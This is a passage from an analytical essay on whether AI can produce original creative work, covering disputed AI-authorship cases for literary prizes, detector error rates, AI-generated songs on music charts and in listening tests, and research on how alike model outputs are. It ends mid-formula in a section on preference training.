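| Work | Prize | Evidence offered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamir Nazir, "The Serpent in the Grove" | Commonwealth Short Story Prize | Phrases typical of ChatGPT; detector results | The organisers were convinced AI had not written it |
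| Thélyson Orélien, *C'était ça ou mourir* | Prix du Roman Fnac | Detector results; traces of AI in draft files | Removed from the Goncourt list; his Quebec publisher dropped him |
| Simbarashe Kundizeza, "The Blue Fighter" | Caine Prize for African Writing | Detector results | Cleared after interviews and a study of his drafts |
| David Silva Rojas, *Donde el agua trabaja* | Almadía's novel award | Detector results | The publisher upheld the award |

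Nazir's story won the regional prize for the Caribbean. The competition drew 7,806 entries of 2,000 to 5,000 words each, according to Newswav. Scroll.in reports that the writer Nabeel Qureshi said some passages read like ChatGPT, and that the Commonwealth Foundation replied that it stood by its judges. The British magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, ran its own AI analysis and got mixed results, according to NDTV. The story then won the overall prize. AInauten's *Short story accused of being AI-written wins overall Commonwealth prize* quotes the chair of the judges, who called it "original, poetic and deeply moving".

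Orélien's novel, about a schoolteacher who flees the gangs of Port-au-Prince, was the larger success. Puliafito (2026), in *Un successo letterario travolto dalle ia*, reports that it sold about 35,000 copies in France, and that 400 booksellers and 400 readers choose the books for the Fnac prize. Hours after the novel won that prize in September, an anonymous account claimed that AI had written nearly all of it. The Goncourt academy took the novel off its list that week. Its president later cited both suspected AI use and plagiarism, according to RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026). La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026) reports that in October the publisher Boréal announced that AI had been part of the writing process, although Orélien had repeatedly assured it otherwise. The new evidence was traces in the metadata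 of his working files. Legouge (2026), in *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score*, notes that these traces don't show what the AI did. Orélien still maintains that he wrote the book.

The case against Silva Rojas rests on AI-detection software. *The Part About the Machines* (Tipismana Urbano, 2026) describes an *El País* report that Pangram attributed to AI 99% of Silva Rojas's novel and 84% of the Instagram post in which he denied using it. The Mexican publisher Almadía examined material he provided and stood by its decision, but did not say what the material was.

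### How far to trust a detector

Much depends on Pangram, which is far better than the tools behind the widespread belief that detectors flag *Frankenstein*. Tipismana Urbano traces some of those screenshots to a fraudulent program that labels human writing as artificial and then charges to "humanize" it. Pangram's makers report that it wrongly flags 0.009% of human texts in English and misses 0.37% of AI texts, and outside researchers have found error rates in that range. If people had written all 7,806 Commonwealth entries, in English and without AI, the expected number of false alarms would be

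7,806 × 0.00009 ≈ 0.7

So a flag on one winner, let alone several, would be surprising if the published rate applied to prize fiction.

The detector's published error rate may not apply here, however. Silva Rojas writes in Spanish and Orélien in French, and an essay that Thomas mentions argues that the detector reacts to Orélien's Creole-influenced style. A French blogger tested this by running 20 texts Orélien wrote between 2010 and 2017 through the same program. It labelled 14 as human, six as mixed and none as AI. Thomas treats this as evidence against Orélien, since the detector did not classify his old style as AI. But no language model of those years could have helped him write the six mixed texts, so the detector wrongly found signs of AI in six of the 20, far more often than its published rate would suggest.

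A clean result from an AI detector also proves little. After the Orélien affair, all eight novels on the Goncourt's second list were run through Pangram, according to RTL's *De l'IA cachée dans les romans du Goncourt ?* (2026). That test would probably catch an author who had pasted in a chatbot's prose but miss one who had fine-tuned a model, since Pangram's detector recognised only 3% of fine-tuned passages in the 2025 experiment.

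Records of how a writer worked are better evidence than a detector's result. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that the prize cleared Kundizeza after its reviewers interviewed him and analysed the data attached to his drafts. A detector had attributed his whole story to AI, apart from lines quoted from someone else's poem. The prize's chair called the evidence clear, and the organisers now require AI declarations from shortlisted writers and the publishers who submit stories.

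These disputes don't settle what models can write. If AI wrote most of any of the books, experienced judges gave a prize to machine-made fiction. If it wrote none of them, neither readers nor software can reliably identify machine prose. Either answer is a problem for someone who says that AI fiction is obviously bad, but a disputed case can't refute the claim that models could never produce novel work. Orélien's book comes closest to a counterexample, since his own publisher says he used AI. But nobody has established how much he used, and he has admitted plagiarism, which counts against the book's originality whoever wrote it.

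Prizes and sales are imperfect measures of quality even without these doubts. Orélien's French publisher bought the novel at auction, and it came out in autumn, when French newspapers give new novels the most attention. Judges can also be wrong. Tipismana Urbano, for example, calls Silva Rojas's novel "a pretty bad book".

Expert readers have preferred some passages written by models to those of trained writers, which refutes the claim that no model could write such a passage. The reports from 2023 and 2024 that models wrote much worse than professionals are still accurate for those models with ordinary prompts. Whether a model can write a whole novel as good as the best human ones is still an open question, as is the Pulitzer task in Marcus and Brundage's bet. In *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, Dancey-Downs opposes a new French prize for machine-made novels, but the prize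 might at least produce books whose authorship nobody disputes.

### Having something to say

In March 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published a metafictional short story about AI and grief that an unreleased model had written at his request. The novelist Jeanette Winterson called it "beautiful and moving" in *The Guardian*, while other writers found it hollow. Altman chose the subject and picked the best of an unknown number of attempts. The subject also helped, because a model can write about a machine's lack of memories and feelings without experience of anything else.

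In one of the story's most striking phrases, the narrator calls itself "a democracy of ghosts", words Vladimir Nabokov had used with a different meaning in his 1957 novel *Pnin*. Here they refer to the many dead and absent writers whose voices a language model draws on. The story contains no sign that the words are borrowed, so they are hard to defend as an allusion, which a writer expects the reader to recognise. The remix view is most convincing here, where a recognisable phrase from another writer appears in a text that is otherwise new.

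Tipismana Urbano's complaint about Silva Rojas's novel suggests what critics may mean when they say a model has nothing to say. The heroine leaves the Andean town of Ayacucho to work the land of a winery in Ica, on the Peruvian coast. Tipismana Urbano, whose family comes from both places and includes generations of farm workers, finds the book full of "mawkish clichés" about working-class life there. A writer who has only read about such a life tends to repeat what others have written about it. Since this is a claim about the text, readers who know a place could test it by judging stories about it without being told who wrote them. Tipismana Urbano's opinion is very weak evidence, because it is one critic's view of one book, formed after the accusation and while the authorship was in dispute.

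However, readers also value some things outside the text. Kundizeza defended "The Blue Fighter" as a deeply personal story that drew on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic turmoil. Readers who believe him take the story partly as testimony. If a model had written the same words, they would still describe the hardship accurately, but nobody would be vouching for them.

Therefore, no story a model might write can test Chiang's version of the claim, that fiction needs an author who intends to communicate. Winterson's response to the model-written story Altman posted refutes a weaker version, that no serious reader would find meaning in a machine's story. An intermediate version is that models lack the experience to write anything true that other people have not already written. That question is still open, and 450-word passages in another writer's style can't settle it.

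## AI-generated songs on charts and in listening tests

The argument that art needs experience of life has long been made about music. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether a computer program would ever write beautiful music, and answered "Yes, but not soon." Until then he expected only "forgeries", shallow imitations of the grammar of older music. He claimed that a program that composed like Chopin or Bach would have to wander the world by itself, "fighting its way through the maze of life".

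Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI), a program by the composer David Cope, fits the view that generative programs only remix existing work better than almost any other. It cut scores by one composer into short fragments and labelled each by its role in the phrase. It also looked for patterns that recurred across several pieces, which Cope called signatures. To compose, it joined fragments so that each led naturally to the next, and kept the signatures in their usual places.

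Hofstadter played one of EMI's Chopin-style mazurkas at the piano in the 1990s. He later wrote that he would not have doubted its expressiveness if he had been told a person composed it. At the University of Oregon in 1997, an audience heard one piece by Bach and two in his style, one by the music theorist Steve Larson and one by EMI. The audience thought Bach had written EMI's piece and the computer had written Larson's.

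One vote on three pieces is weak evidence, and Cope could choose which of EMI's many pieces to show people. But the result shook Hofstadter, who had every reason to resist it. He wondered whether Chopin, music or the human mind was shallower than he had thought. A less drastic explanation is that Chopin's life shaped his music, and EMI's pieces were expressive because they reused fragments of it. In that case, a program without a life of its own can write expressive music if it has access to the work of people who had one, as today's models do. Hofstadter took some comfort from the fact that EMI had not created a style.

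Musicians returned to the argument once chatbots could write lyrics. In January 2023 the songwriter Nick Cave answered a fan who had sent him a ChatGPT lyric in his style. Songs come out of suffering, he wrote, and "Data doesn't suffer." He allowed that a machine's song might one day seem indistinguishable from an original, but he said it would always be a replication, a claim no song could refute. That May, Sting told the BBC that he didn't expect AI songs that express emotion to move him, though AI might work for dance music. A blind test could check this prediction, but only with Sting as the listener.

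The wider public worries more about quality. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 54% of 9,000 people in eight countries expect AI to bring more low-quality, generic-sounding music to streaming services, up from 51% in 2025. The easiest version of these doubts to test is the prediction that people will not choose to hear a song that a machine composed and sang.

### From a prompt to a song

Services such as Suno and Udio turn a short description into a finished recording, with singing, in a few minutes. They have published little about their designs, but open systems give a good idea of how such a service can work. A program called a codec first compresses recorded music into tokens. In *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023), Copet and colleagues at Meta used 50 time steps a second with four tokens at each step. At that rate a three-minute song takes

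180 × 50 × 4 = 36,000 tokens

A language model generates these tokens from a description of the music, much as a chatbot generates words, and the codec turns them back into sound. Meta's model made short instrumental pieces. YuE, an open model from 2025, generates the voice and accompaniment together and can follow a user's lyrics for up to five minutes.

EMI reused recognisable scraps of Bach, whereas each of these tokens describes only one layer of a fiftieth of a second of audio. A model can still combine them into a copyrighted tune. The three largest record companies sued Suno and Udio in 2024, and their complaint against Suno included outputs that closely resembled "Johnny B. Goode". The companies had used prompts designed to reproduce the song, including some of its lyrics, so the examples show that the model could copy but not how often it does so for ordinary users.

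Users of a song generator such as Suno can leave even the lyrics to it or do much of the work themselves. Lee Yong-seok and Choi Sung-hyuk, two Korean composers, do much of the work on the AI-sung ballads they release as MEOMURU. The Korea Daily's *AI musician Meomure* (2026) describes how they made their November single. They wrote the lyrics, had Suno generate melodies, and moved the promising passages into Cubase, a music editing program. There they reworked the chords and arrangement, then fed the result back into Suno. People played the guitars and bass, sang the choruses and mixed the recording, while Suno supplied the lead voice. The process took about a month.

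Nobody knows how typical this is. SIQA's *AI Music Intelligence Report* (2026) puts the share of songs with a meaningful human contribution at 86%. But SIQA promotes AI music, and its figure covers 1,743 songs that people submitted to its chart. Someone who typed one sentence and uploaded the result is probably less likely to submit a song.

### Telling, preferring and finding original

Listening tests can measure whether people can tell machine music from human music, whether they prefer one, and whether they find either original. Most tests measure only the first.

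The most widely quoted one was part of a November 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos for Deezer, a French streaming service. According to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 97% of respondents "couldn't tell the difference" when they heard two AI songs and one real one. That sounds as if they were guessing, but guessing should have gone better. If passing meant labelling all three songs correctly, someone who tossed a coin for each would pass one time in eight, or 12.5%, and only 3% passed. Suppose listeners had the same chance q of being right about each song. Then

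q³ = 0.03, so q ≈ 0.31

which is well below one half. The AI songs probably sounded human enough to mislead people, although "don't know" answers may also have lowered the score. Three songs are far too few for a general estimate, and a different choice could have given a very different percentage. The result is good evidence that some AI songs fool nearly everyone.

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether listeners could pick out the AI-generated song from a pair in which the other was by a person. The AI songs had been made with Suno and shared online by its users. The researchers did not make or choose them, so they could not favour unusually good or bad ones. Listeners did about as well as chance when the pairs were matched at random. When the two songs were similar, they were right about two times in three, and they mostly mentioned the voice and technical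 flaws in the sound. People can therefore hear a difference when they compare similar songs, but someone listening to a playlist at home has no such comparison to make.

Preference is harder to measure, because people's opinion of a song depends on who they think made it. Shank and colleagues (2023), in *AI composer bias*, gave listeners the same classical excerpts with different information about the composer. Listeners liked the music less when they believed an AI had composed it, so someone who dislikes a song they know is AI-made may be reacting partly to the label. The label made no difference for electronic music, perhaps because people expect it to sound mechanical. This gives some support to Sting's exception for dance music.

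Blind ratings remove that problem. In *Deep learning's shallow gains* (Yin and colleagues, 2023), 50 listeners with fairly strong musical knowledge rated unlabelled 30-second excerpts composed by people and by several kinds of program. They rated six qualities, including melody, harmony and aesthetic pleasure. Human music scored clearly higher. The best neural network did no better than a much simpler program that chose each musical event based on what usually follows the previous one. The study is a fair record of what these systems could do, but it is a poor guide to pop songs from 2026 because the systems wrote notes in classical styles and came before today's song generators.

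*A good algorithm does not steal – it imitates* (2021), by some of the same researchers, had measured originality directly. They first measured how much human composers in a collection borrow from themselves and one another, then how much a neural network's pieces overlapped with its training music. The network was less original than the human baseline, and with longer training it began to reproduce excerpts from that music. DeepMind compared AlphaCode's programs with a similar human baseline, with a better result for the machine. Suno and Udio have not published their training data, so outsiders cannot run this check on the songs that reach the charts.

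### Seven chart placings

Charts record what people buy and listen to outside experiments, but depending on the chart, a number one song may have had only a few thousand downloads or the largest audience in a country.

| Song | Highest place | What the place measures | People's part | Rule on AI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Velvet Sundown, "Dust on the Wind" | No. 1 on Spotify's Viral 50 in Britain, Norway and Sweden, mid-2025 | Fast growth in plays and shares, with no fixed number | "Creative direction" | None |
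| Breaking Rust, "Walk My Walk" | No. 1 on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales, November 2025 | US downloads, about 3,000 that week | Undisclosed | No exclusion |
| Xania Monet, "How Was I Supposed to Know?" | No. 30 on Billboard's Adult R&B Airplay, November 2025 | Plays on US radio; no sales or streams needed | Lyrics | No exclusion |
| Jacub, "Jag vet, du är inte min" | No. 1 on Spotify in Sweden, January 2026 | Streams, about five million within weeks | Disputed | National chart excludes mainly AI-made songs |
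| A version of "Like a Prayer" | No. 2 on the ARIA top 20 Australian singles chart, May 2026 | Sales and streams in Australia | An existing song; a producer's remake | No exclusion until late August |
| Fenix Flexin, "Rubberz" | No. 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, summer 2026 | US streams, radio and sales; usually millions of streams a week | Disputed | No exclusion |
| MEOMURU, "The Adult I Dreamed Of" | No. 1 on Melon's Top 100, November 2026 | Recent listening on Korea's largest streaming service | Concept, lyrics, editing | Melon rejects songs made only from prompts |

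The Velvet Sundown, supposedly a rock band, appeared on Spotify in June 2025 and had a million monthly listeners within weeks. Its page then described it as a synthetic project. Spotify counts anyone who has played an artist at least once in 28 days as a monthly listener, and many of them heard the band through playlists without looking for it.

Breaking Rust's first place is even less informative. ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026) points out that a song needs only about a thousand sales to appear on that chart, because few people still buy downloads. At $1.29 each, 3,000 copies cost less than $4,000, so one person could have put the song at the top, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

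Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, uses Suno to turn her poems into songs for an invented singer, Xania Monet. Monet's lower position on the airplay chart is better evidence, because a song enters that chart only if radio programmers at several stations choose it, and they lose listeners if they choose badly. However, some programmers may have played her song because an AI singer was news.

Jacub's song never entered Sweden's official chart, Sverigetopplistan, because the Swedish branch of IFPI, the record industry's international body, judged that it was mainly AI-generated. Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) quotes the song's makers, who replied by crediting "a team of human songwriters, producers, and creators". Both sides could be right, since the makers were defending the writing and the chart's organisers had objected to the recording.

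"Rubberz" was an odd hit for the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin because it is a synthpop song with a vaguely British voice. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated* (2026) reports that some listeners suspected AI from early snippets, and that he denied it. Another producer then reproduced the vocal style with a song generator called Treblo, and Treblo's detector labelled the song "Very likely Treblo". In August Flexin admitted using AI, but said it had nothing to do with the recording. Catlin (2026), in *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer*, quotes the producer as saying that Flexin had layered his real voice over Treblo's output. The song stayed popular throughout the dispute, which means many listeners either didn't know about the suspected AI use or didn't care.

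### The song that reached first place

The strongest case is MEOMURU's "The Adult I Dreamed Of", a rock ballad about the gap between the adult a child hopes to become and the one they turn into. According to *AI music tops local chart* (Pyo, 2026), the song's two composers wrote the lyrics, and Suno created the melody, arrangement and vocals. The composers then refined the melody and chords and corrected the voice's unnatural Korean pronunciation.

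The song came out on 23 June without established fans or television promotion. The Straits Times' *AI-assisted song climbs South Korean charts* (2026) reported that it spread as background music for short videos, topped YouTube's daily music video chart in Korea in September, and was third on Melon by mid-October. It reached first place on 13 November and stayed there for more than a week. A single burst of curiosity or a few bulk purchases would not easily explain such a slow climb.

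On 29 November it also won *Inkigayo*, a weekly television contest between pop songs. *AI-voiced song beats TXT, ILLIT to top local music show, reigniting debate* (Pyo, 2026) breaks down the song's 4,997 points: 4,883 came from digital listening, 113 from broadcast airplay and one from advance voting by viewers. It got nothing for album sales, social media or live votes. The girl group ILLIT came second with 4,834 points, so the digital score alone would have been enough to win. The singer doesn't exist, and the song won because many people played it, with almost no points from the things fans do, such as buying albums and voting.

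Listeners may have responded mainly to the human-written lyrics. The critic Park Hee-a told The Korea Times (*AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions*, 2026) that the song's success matters because the public can no longer distinguish AI music from human music. Its chart position isn't evidence of that, since the composers had disclosed the AI voice in the album notes and many people knew. One commenter quoted in *真人歌手臉往哪擺？* (Tracy, 2026) knew that an AI was singing and cried anyway. That is slight evidence against Hofstadter's original claim about moving music, and better evidence against the idea that knowing the singer is an AI always spoils a song.

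### New rules for charts

It may soon become hard for AI-generated songs to reach official charts. In July 2026 eleven record companies, including the three largest, proposed that a song made with generative AI should qualify only if the AI service is properly licensed, people made most of the song, and nobody manipulated its streams (Houghton, 2026, *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards*). The next day, IFPI began applying these conditions to charts it runs in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia.

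Australia's chart body, ARIA, followed at the end of August. It requires that "humans wrote the song and performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments", according to Rock 102's *Australia’s music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*. MEOMURU's hit would fail because of the voice alone. ARIA's chief executive said that the chart would remain a transparent measurement of what Australia consumes, but also that rewarding unlicensed AI output would undercut the business the chart represents, as Stereogum reports in *Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs From Music Charts* (2026). A chart that leaves out popular songs can't fully measure consumption, so a lack of AI songs on such a chart will no longer be evidence that people dislike them.

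These rules also depend on what people can detect. Billboard uses Deezer's software to find AI recordings, but nobody can detect a generated melody or lyric once a person has performed it. The industry's new labels for AI recordings therefore don't cover lyrics or composition. If a model wrote the tune of a current hit and a person sang it, the charts would count the song as human-made.

### Half the uploads and few of the streams

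For every song in the table, there are millions that almost nobody plays. In October 2026, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*, reports that AI-generated tracks first passed half in July, when Deezer also announced plans to delete tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for months. Wendel reports that AI-generated tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters usually have software play a track repeatedly to collect royalties.

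If the 2025 fraud rate still applied, the share of all streams that came from real people playing AI tracks would be roughly

0.15 × 1% = 0.15%  to  0.15 × 3% = 0.45%

This is a rough estimate, because 85% is the highest figure Deezer found and comes from a different year. It also understates what listeners might choose elsewhere, since Deezer removes detected AI tracks from its recommendations. Deezer sells its detection software, so it benefits when other companies see AI music as a problem. Most new human songs also go nearly unheard, while old favourites take up much of people's listening. A fair comparison would set AI uploads against human uploads from the same week, which Deezer's figures don't allow.

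Nearly 57% of the about 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the November survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The two figures come from different groups, and a single track in a library of hundreds was enough to count towards the 57%. Still, the figures suggest that many people have saved AI songs without realising it, and so without any prejudice for or against them.

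### What a chart place proves

Unless somebody cheated, a place on a chart shows that people played, bought or broadcast a song often enough in a given week to qualify under that chart's rules. The chart position of "Walk My Walk" reflects a trivial amount of demand. MEOMURU's reflects about as much demand as a song in Korea can have, which refutes the prediction that people would not choose to hear a machine-composed melody in a machine-produced voice. It doesn't refute the narrower prediction that people would not choose songs a model makes entirely on its own, including the words, with no one choosing among the results. Some of those songs have probably found real listeners, but makers rarely disclose enough for anyone to be sure.

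Chart success is much weaker evidence about novelty. Radio stations, playlists and short videos all favour songs that people can enjoy at once, which helps familiar styles. The hits in the table are a rock ballad, a country song, an R&B song, a remake of a Madonna single and what Stereogum called a "synthpop pastiche". All of them would have fit an established genre in 1995. The same is true of most human hits, so the charts don't show that models are worse at inventing styles than the musicians they compete with.

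### Has an AI song started anything?

"BBL Drizzy" is the best example of an AI song that other musicians built on. In April 2024 the comedian Willonius Hatcher wrote a joke lyric about the rapper Drake and used Udio to turn it into a 1970s-style soul song. The producer Metro Boomin sampled the song for a beat, as a producer might sample an old soul record, and invited people to rap over it. Many did, and Drake himself later rapped over the same sample on a Sexyy Red track.

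A second argument is based on "Rubberz". A Treblo co-founder said someone had used the company's model "to find a sound that millions of people connected with". A faux-British synthpop hit from a Los Angeles rapper is at least unlikely, and he might never have tried it without a machine that could sing in that voice. MEOMURU's composers also say a few companies and artists have asked them about making similar tracks.

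In these cases, though, people copied a joke, a sample or a way of working. "BBL Drizzy" was funny because it sounded so much like old soul, and Hatcher supplied the joke. Nobody has yet named a rhythm, harmony or way of singing that musicians took from an AI song and built on. Hofstadter's remaining comfort about EMI was that it imitated styles without creating one, and this still applies to the AI songs that have become famous.

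The absence of a new style is weak evidence so far, because full songs from a prompt have been widely available only since about the start of 2024, and new equipment often takes longer than that to lead to a new style. Roland released its TB-303 synthesiser in 1981 to imitate a bass guitar, which it did badly. Six years later, producers in Chicago were using its squelching sound to make the first acid house records. Tyga, another rapper who admitted using AI in 2026, compared it to Auto-Tune, a pitch-correction program that singers made into a style by turning it up too far. If song generators follow the same path, a new style may come from someone who makes them do what their developers were trying to prevent.

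## Sameness across many outputs

A proof, a prize-winning story or a hit song is one output, usually picked from many. A critic can accept that all of them are new and still hold a weaker form of the recombination objection, that a model may occasionally produce something new but most of its outputs cluster around the familiar. One disproof of an Erdős conjecture refutes the claim that models never find new mathematics, but it has almost no bearing on the weaker claim, which is about a model's outputs as a whole.

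Homogeneity, the tendency of many outputs to resemble one another, could leave the public with less variety even if every item is good. Millions of people ask the same few models for ideas, and AI tracks already make up about half of the new music Deezer receives. Homogeneity is also a problem for systems such as AlphaCode and FunSearch, which depend on finding a rare good candidate among many, because near-identical candidates waste most of the search. But it is not the same as unoriginality, since fifty near-identical answers could all be new. Variety doesn't guarantee quality either, as random strings of words are extremely varied but worthless.

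### Measuring how alike answers are

Most studies follow roughly the same steps:

1. Put one open-ended request, such as "Write a metaphor about time", to a model many times, or to many models.
2. Use a program called an embedding model to turn each answer into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors a and b, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

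   cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

4. Average over all pairs.
5. Do the same with people's answers to the same request.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers each. A model's three answers compare time to a river (1, 0), a stream (0.96, 0.28) and a thief (0.6, 0.8). The pairs have similarities of 0.96, 0.60 and 0.80, which average 0.79. Three people compare time to a river (1, 0), a thief (0.6, 0.8) and a landlord (0, 1). Their pairs have similarities of 0.60, 0 and 0.80, which average 0.47, so the model's answers are more alike than the people's. The model's 0.79 would mean little without the human average, because any answers to the same question share a topic and some vocabulary.

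Comparing fifty answers from one model with answers from fifty people gives a good estimate of what happens if people hand a task over to the model. But it tests the model's range more harshly than any one person's, since fifty poems by one poet also resemble one another.

### Better stories that were more alike

The best-known experiment with a human comparison studied people using a model, not a model writing alone. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group had no help, the second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and the third could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas.

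The raters judged the stories 5.4% more novel when writers had access to one idea, and 8.1% more novel with up to five. Writers who had scored low on a separate creativity test gained the most, and the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser also measured how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised this by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72. The unaided stories covered a range of only 8.1 points, so the increases were 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the model but the writers collectively produce a narrower set of stories.

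The experiment is strong evidence that the model's ideas caused the change, because writers were randomly assigned access to them. The size of the effect is less certain. Every idea about the sea came from the same GPT-4 prompt, which writers couldn't change. People who write their own prompts would probably get more varied ideas. An eight-sentence story also leaves a writer little room to depart from the starting idea.

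Models' own answers are also alike. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave standard creativity tests to models and people, and found that the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) notes that the difference remained after Wenger and Kenett allowed for the structure of the answers. One such test asks for words that are as unrelated as possible. When six small models took it in *CreativityNeuro* (2026), on average a quarter of each model's words came from its ten most frequent, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most common words in all three model families.

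### Rivers of time

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested far more models on requests that real chatbot users had made. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests, chose 100 and had each of 25 models answer each one 50 times. In 79% of cases, the 50 answers from one model to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair.

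Some of the overlaps were word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, both advertised a phone case with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Jiang and colleagues plotted all 1,250 answers to the request about time in two dimensions and saw two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a small one around "time is a weaver".

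*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) disputed both the clusters and the baseline. Schaeffer's team collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models and obtained 2,150 answers from 43 models in the original study. A two-dimensional plot of the vectors representing these answers discards most of the information in them, so the team used a language model to identify what each answer compared time to.

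| Time compared to | New answers | Original researchers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The shares can add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. The answers had one dominant idea and many rare ones, rather than the two clusters originally described. If nine answers in ten use the river, the example is more repetitive than the original researchers reported. The example also favours their case, because time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

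The objection to the baseline is more serious. Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.1. Any sensible answers to the same request would be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a river and a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them passed the 0.8 mark that was supposed to indicate convergence. In one of the original tests, 61% of all same-request pairs passed it, which is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. So a real effect remains, but it is much smaller than the gap between 0.8 and 0.1 suggests.

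Neither study has human answers to the same requests. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a crowd of people might choose that comparison very often too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online pilot to find out, but they suspected that most of the "human" answers came from language models and discarded them. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* more cautiously describes the figure for unrelated requests as only a reference for the scale.

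### Three years of models

If homogeneity were a fault only of early chatbots, newer ones should give more varied answers. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* once and listed unusual uses for ten everyday objects. The researchers divided the releases into nine periods and compared each model only with models from other companies in the same period. They measured the distance between answers as 1 minus cosine similarity, so a lower figure means more similar answers.

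On the unusual-uses test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On the 100 requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different models representing each company, and the trend was downward every time.

The direction of the change is therefore fairly certain for these tests, but the larger fall is hard to interpret because the researchers turned each model's whole list of uses into a single vector. If newer models write lists of similar length and layout, the distance could shrink even if the lists share no more ideas than before. With only one answer per request, the tests also can't measure how much a model's answers vary when someone asks again. The smaller fall, on ordinary requests, amounts to little change in three years. Schaeffer and colleagues' results for newer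 models support that reading. Answers from a single model had an average similarity of 0.805, about what Jiang and colleagues had found. None of these results suggests that the sameness is going away by itself.

### A million poems

Fifty answers are too few to show what a model produces once in ten thousand tries. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open models write about 1.1 million English poems in 15 forms, from haiku to free verse, on 248 topics. Other models wrote many of the requests so that no single wording would shape the results.

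The poems are very repetitive as a group. The word "light" appears in more than 40% of every model's poems. One small model from the French company Mistral used it in 65%, and Mistral's models began 17% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". When asked for a haiku about prison, a model from the Allen Institute for AI began with "Cold stone walls confine" and one from Meta began with "Cold steel walls confine".

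But the models could produce many more rhymes than they usually used. Even the most limited one rhymed nearly 3,800 different words, in almost 10,000 different pairs. Across the 16 models, the most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for between 31% and 50% of all uses, compared with 12% in 1,442 published poems by people.

That comparison exaggerates the difference. Each model wrote roughly 70,000 poems, and a larger collection contains many more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs and covers more of the total. Published poets are also a demanding standard. The models' long tail is also less impressive than its size suggests. Some of the rare words are leftover formatting or mistakes such as "unrelentless", and Matthews and Hamilton did not judge whether the unusual poems were any good.

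Their main conclusion holds despite these problems. They call the models "lazy", meaning that the models can produce varied work but seldom do. A critic who reads twenty chatbot poems may correctly notice that the model keeps using the same few rhymes, but would be wrong to conclude that it can't produce others.

### Where the sameness comes from

Predicting likely words, which people often blame for this sameness, is at best an incomplete explanation because a model does not always output the most likely token. If 30% of human descriptions of time compare it to a river, a model that predicts people perfectly will make that comparison in 30% of its descriptions too.

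Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, turned this into a theorem. Let C be the chance that two independent answers to the same request match, let p stand for people and q for the model. Then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

where KL(p‖q) measures how much worse the model predicts human answers than a perfect predictor would. If two people's answers match 30% of the time and KL is 0.01, the model's answers must match between 20% and 40% of the time. A model can be far more repetitive than people only if it predicts them badly.

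Developers do not stop at prediction, however. To make a chatbot, they usually train the model on example answers (instruction tuning) and then on judgements about which of two answers is better (preference training). Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that the people who make these judgements tend to favour familiar text. In the standard theory of preference training, the ideal result gives each answer y a probability

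π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

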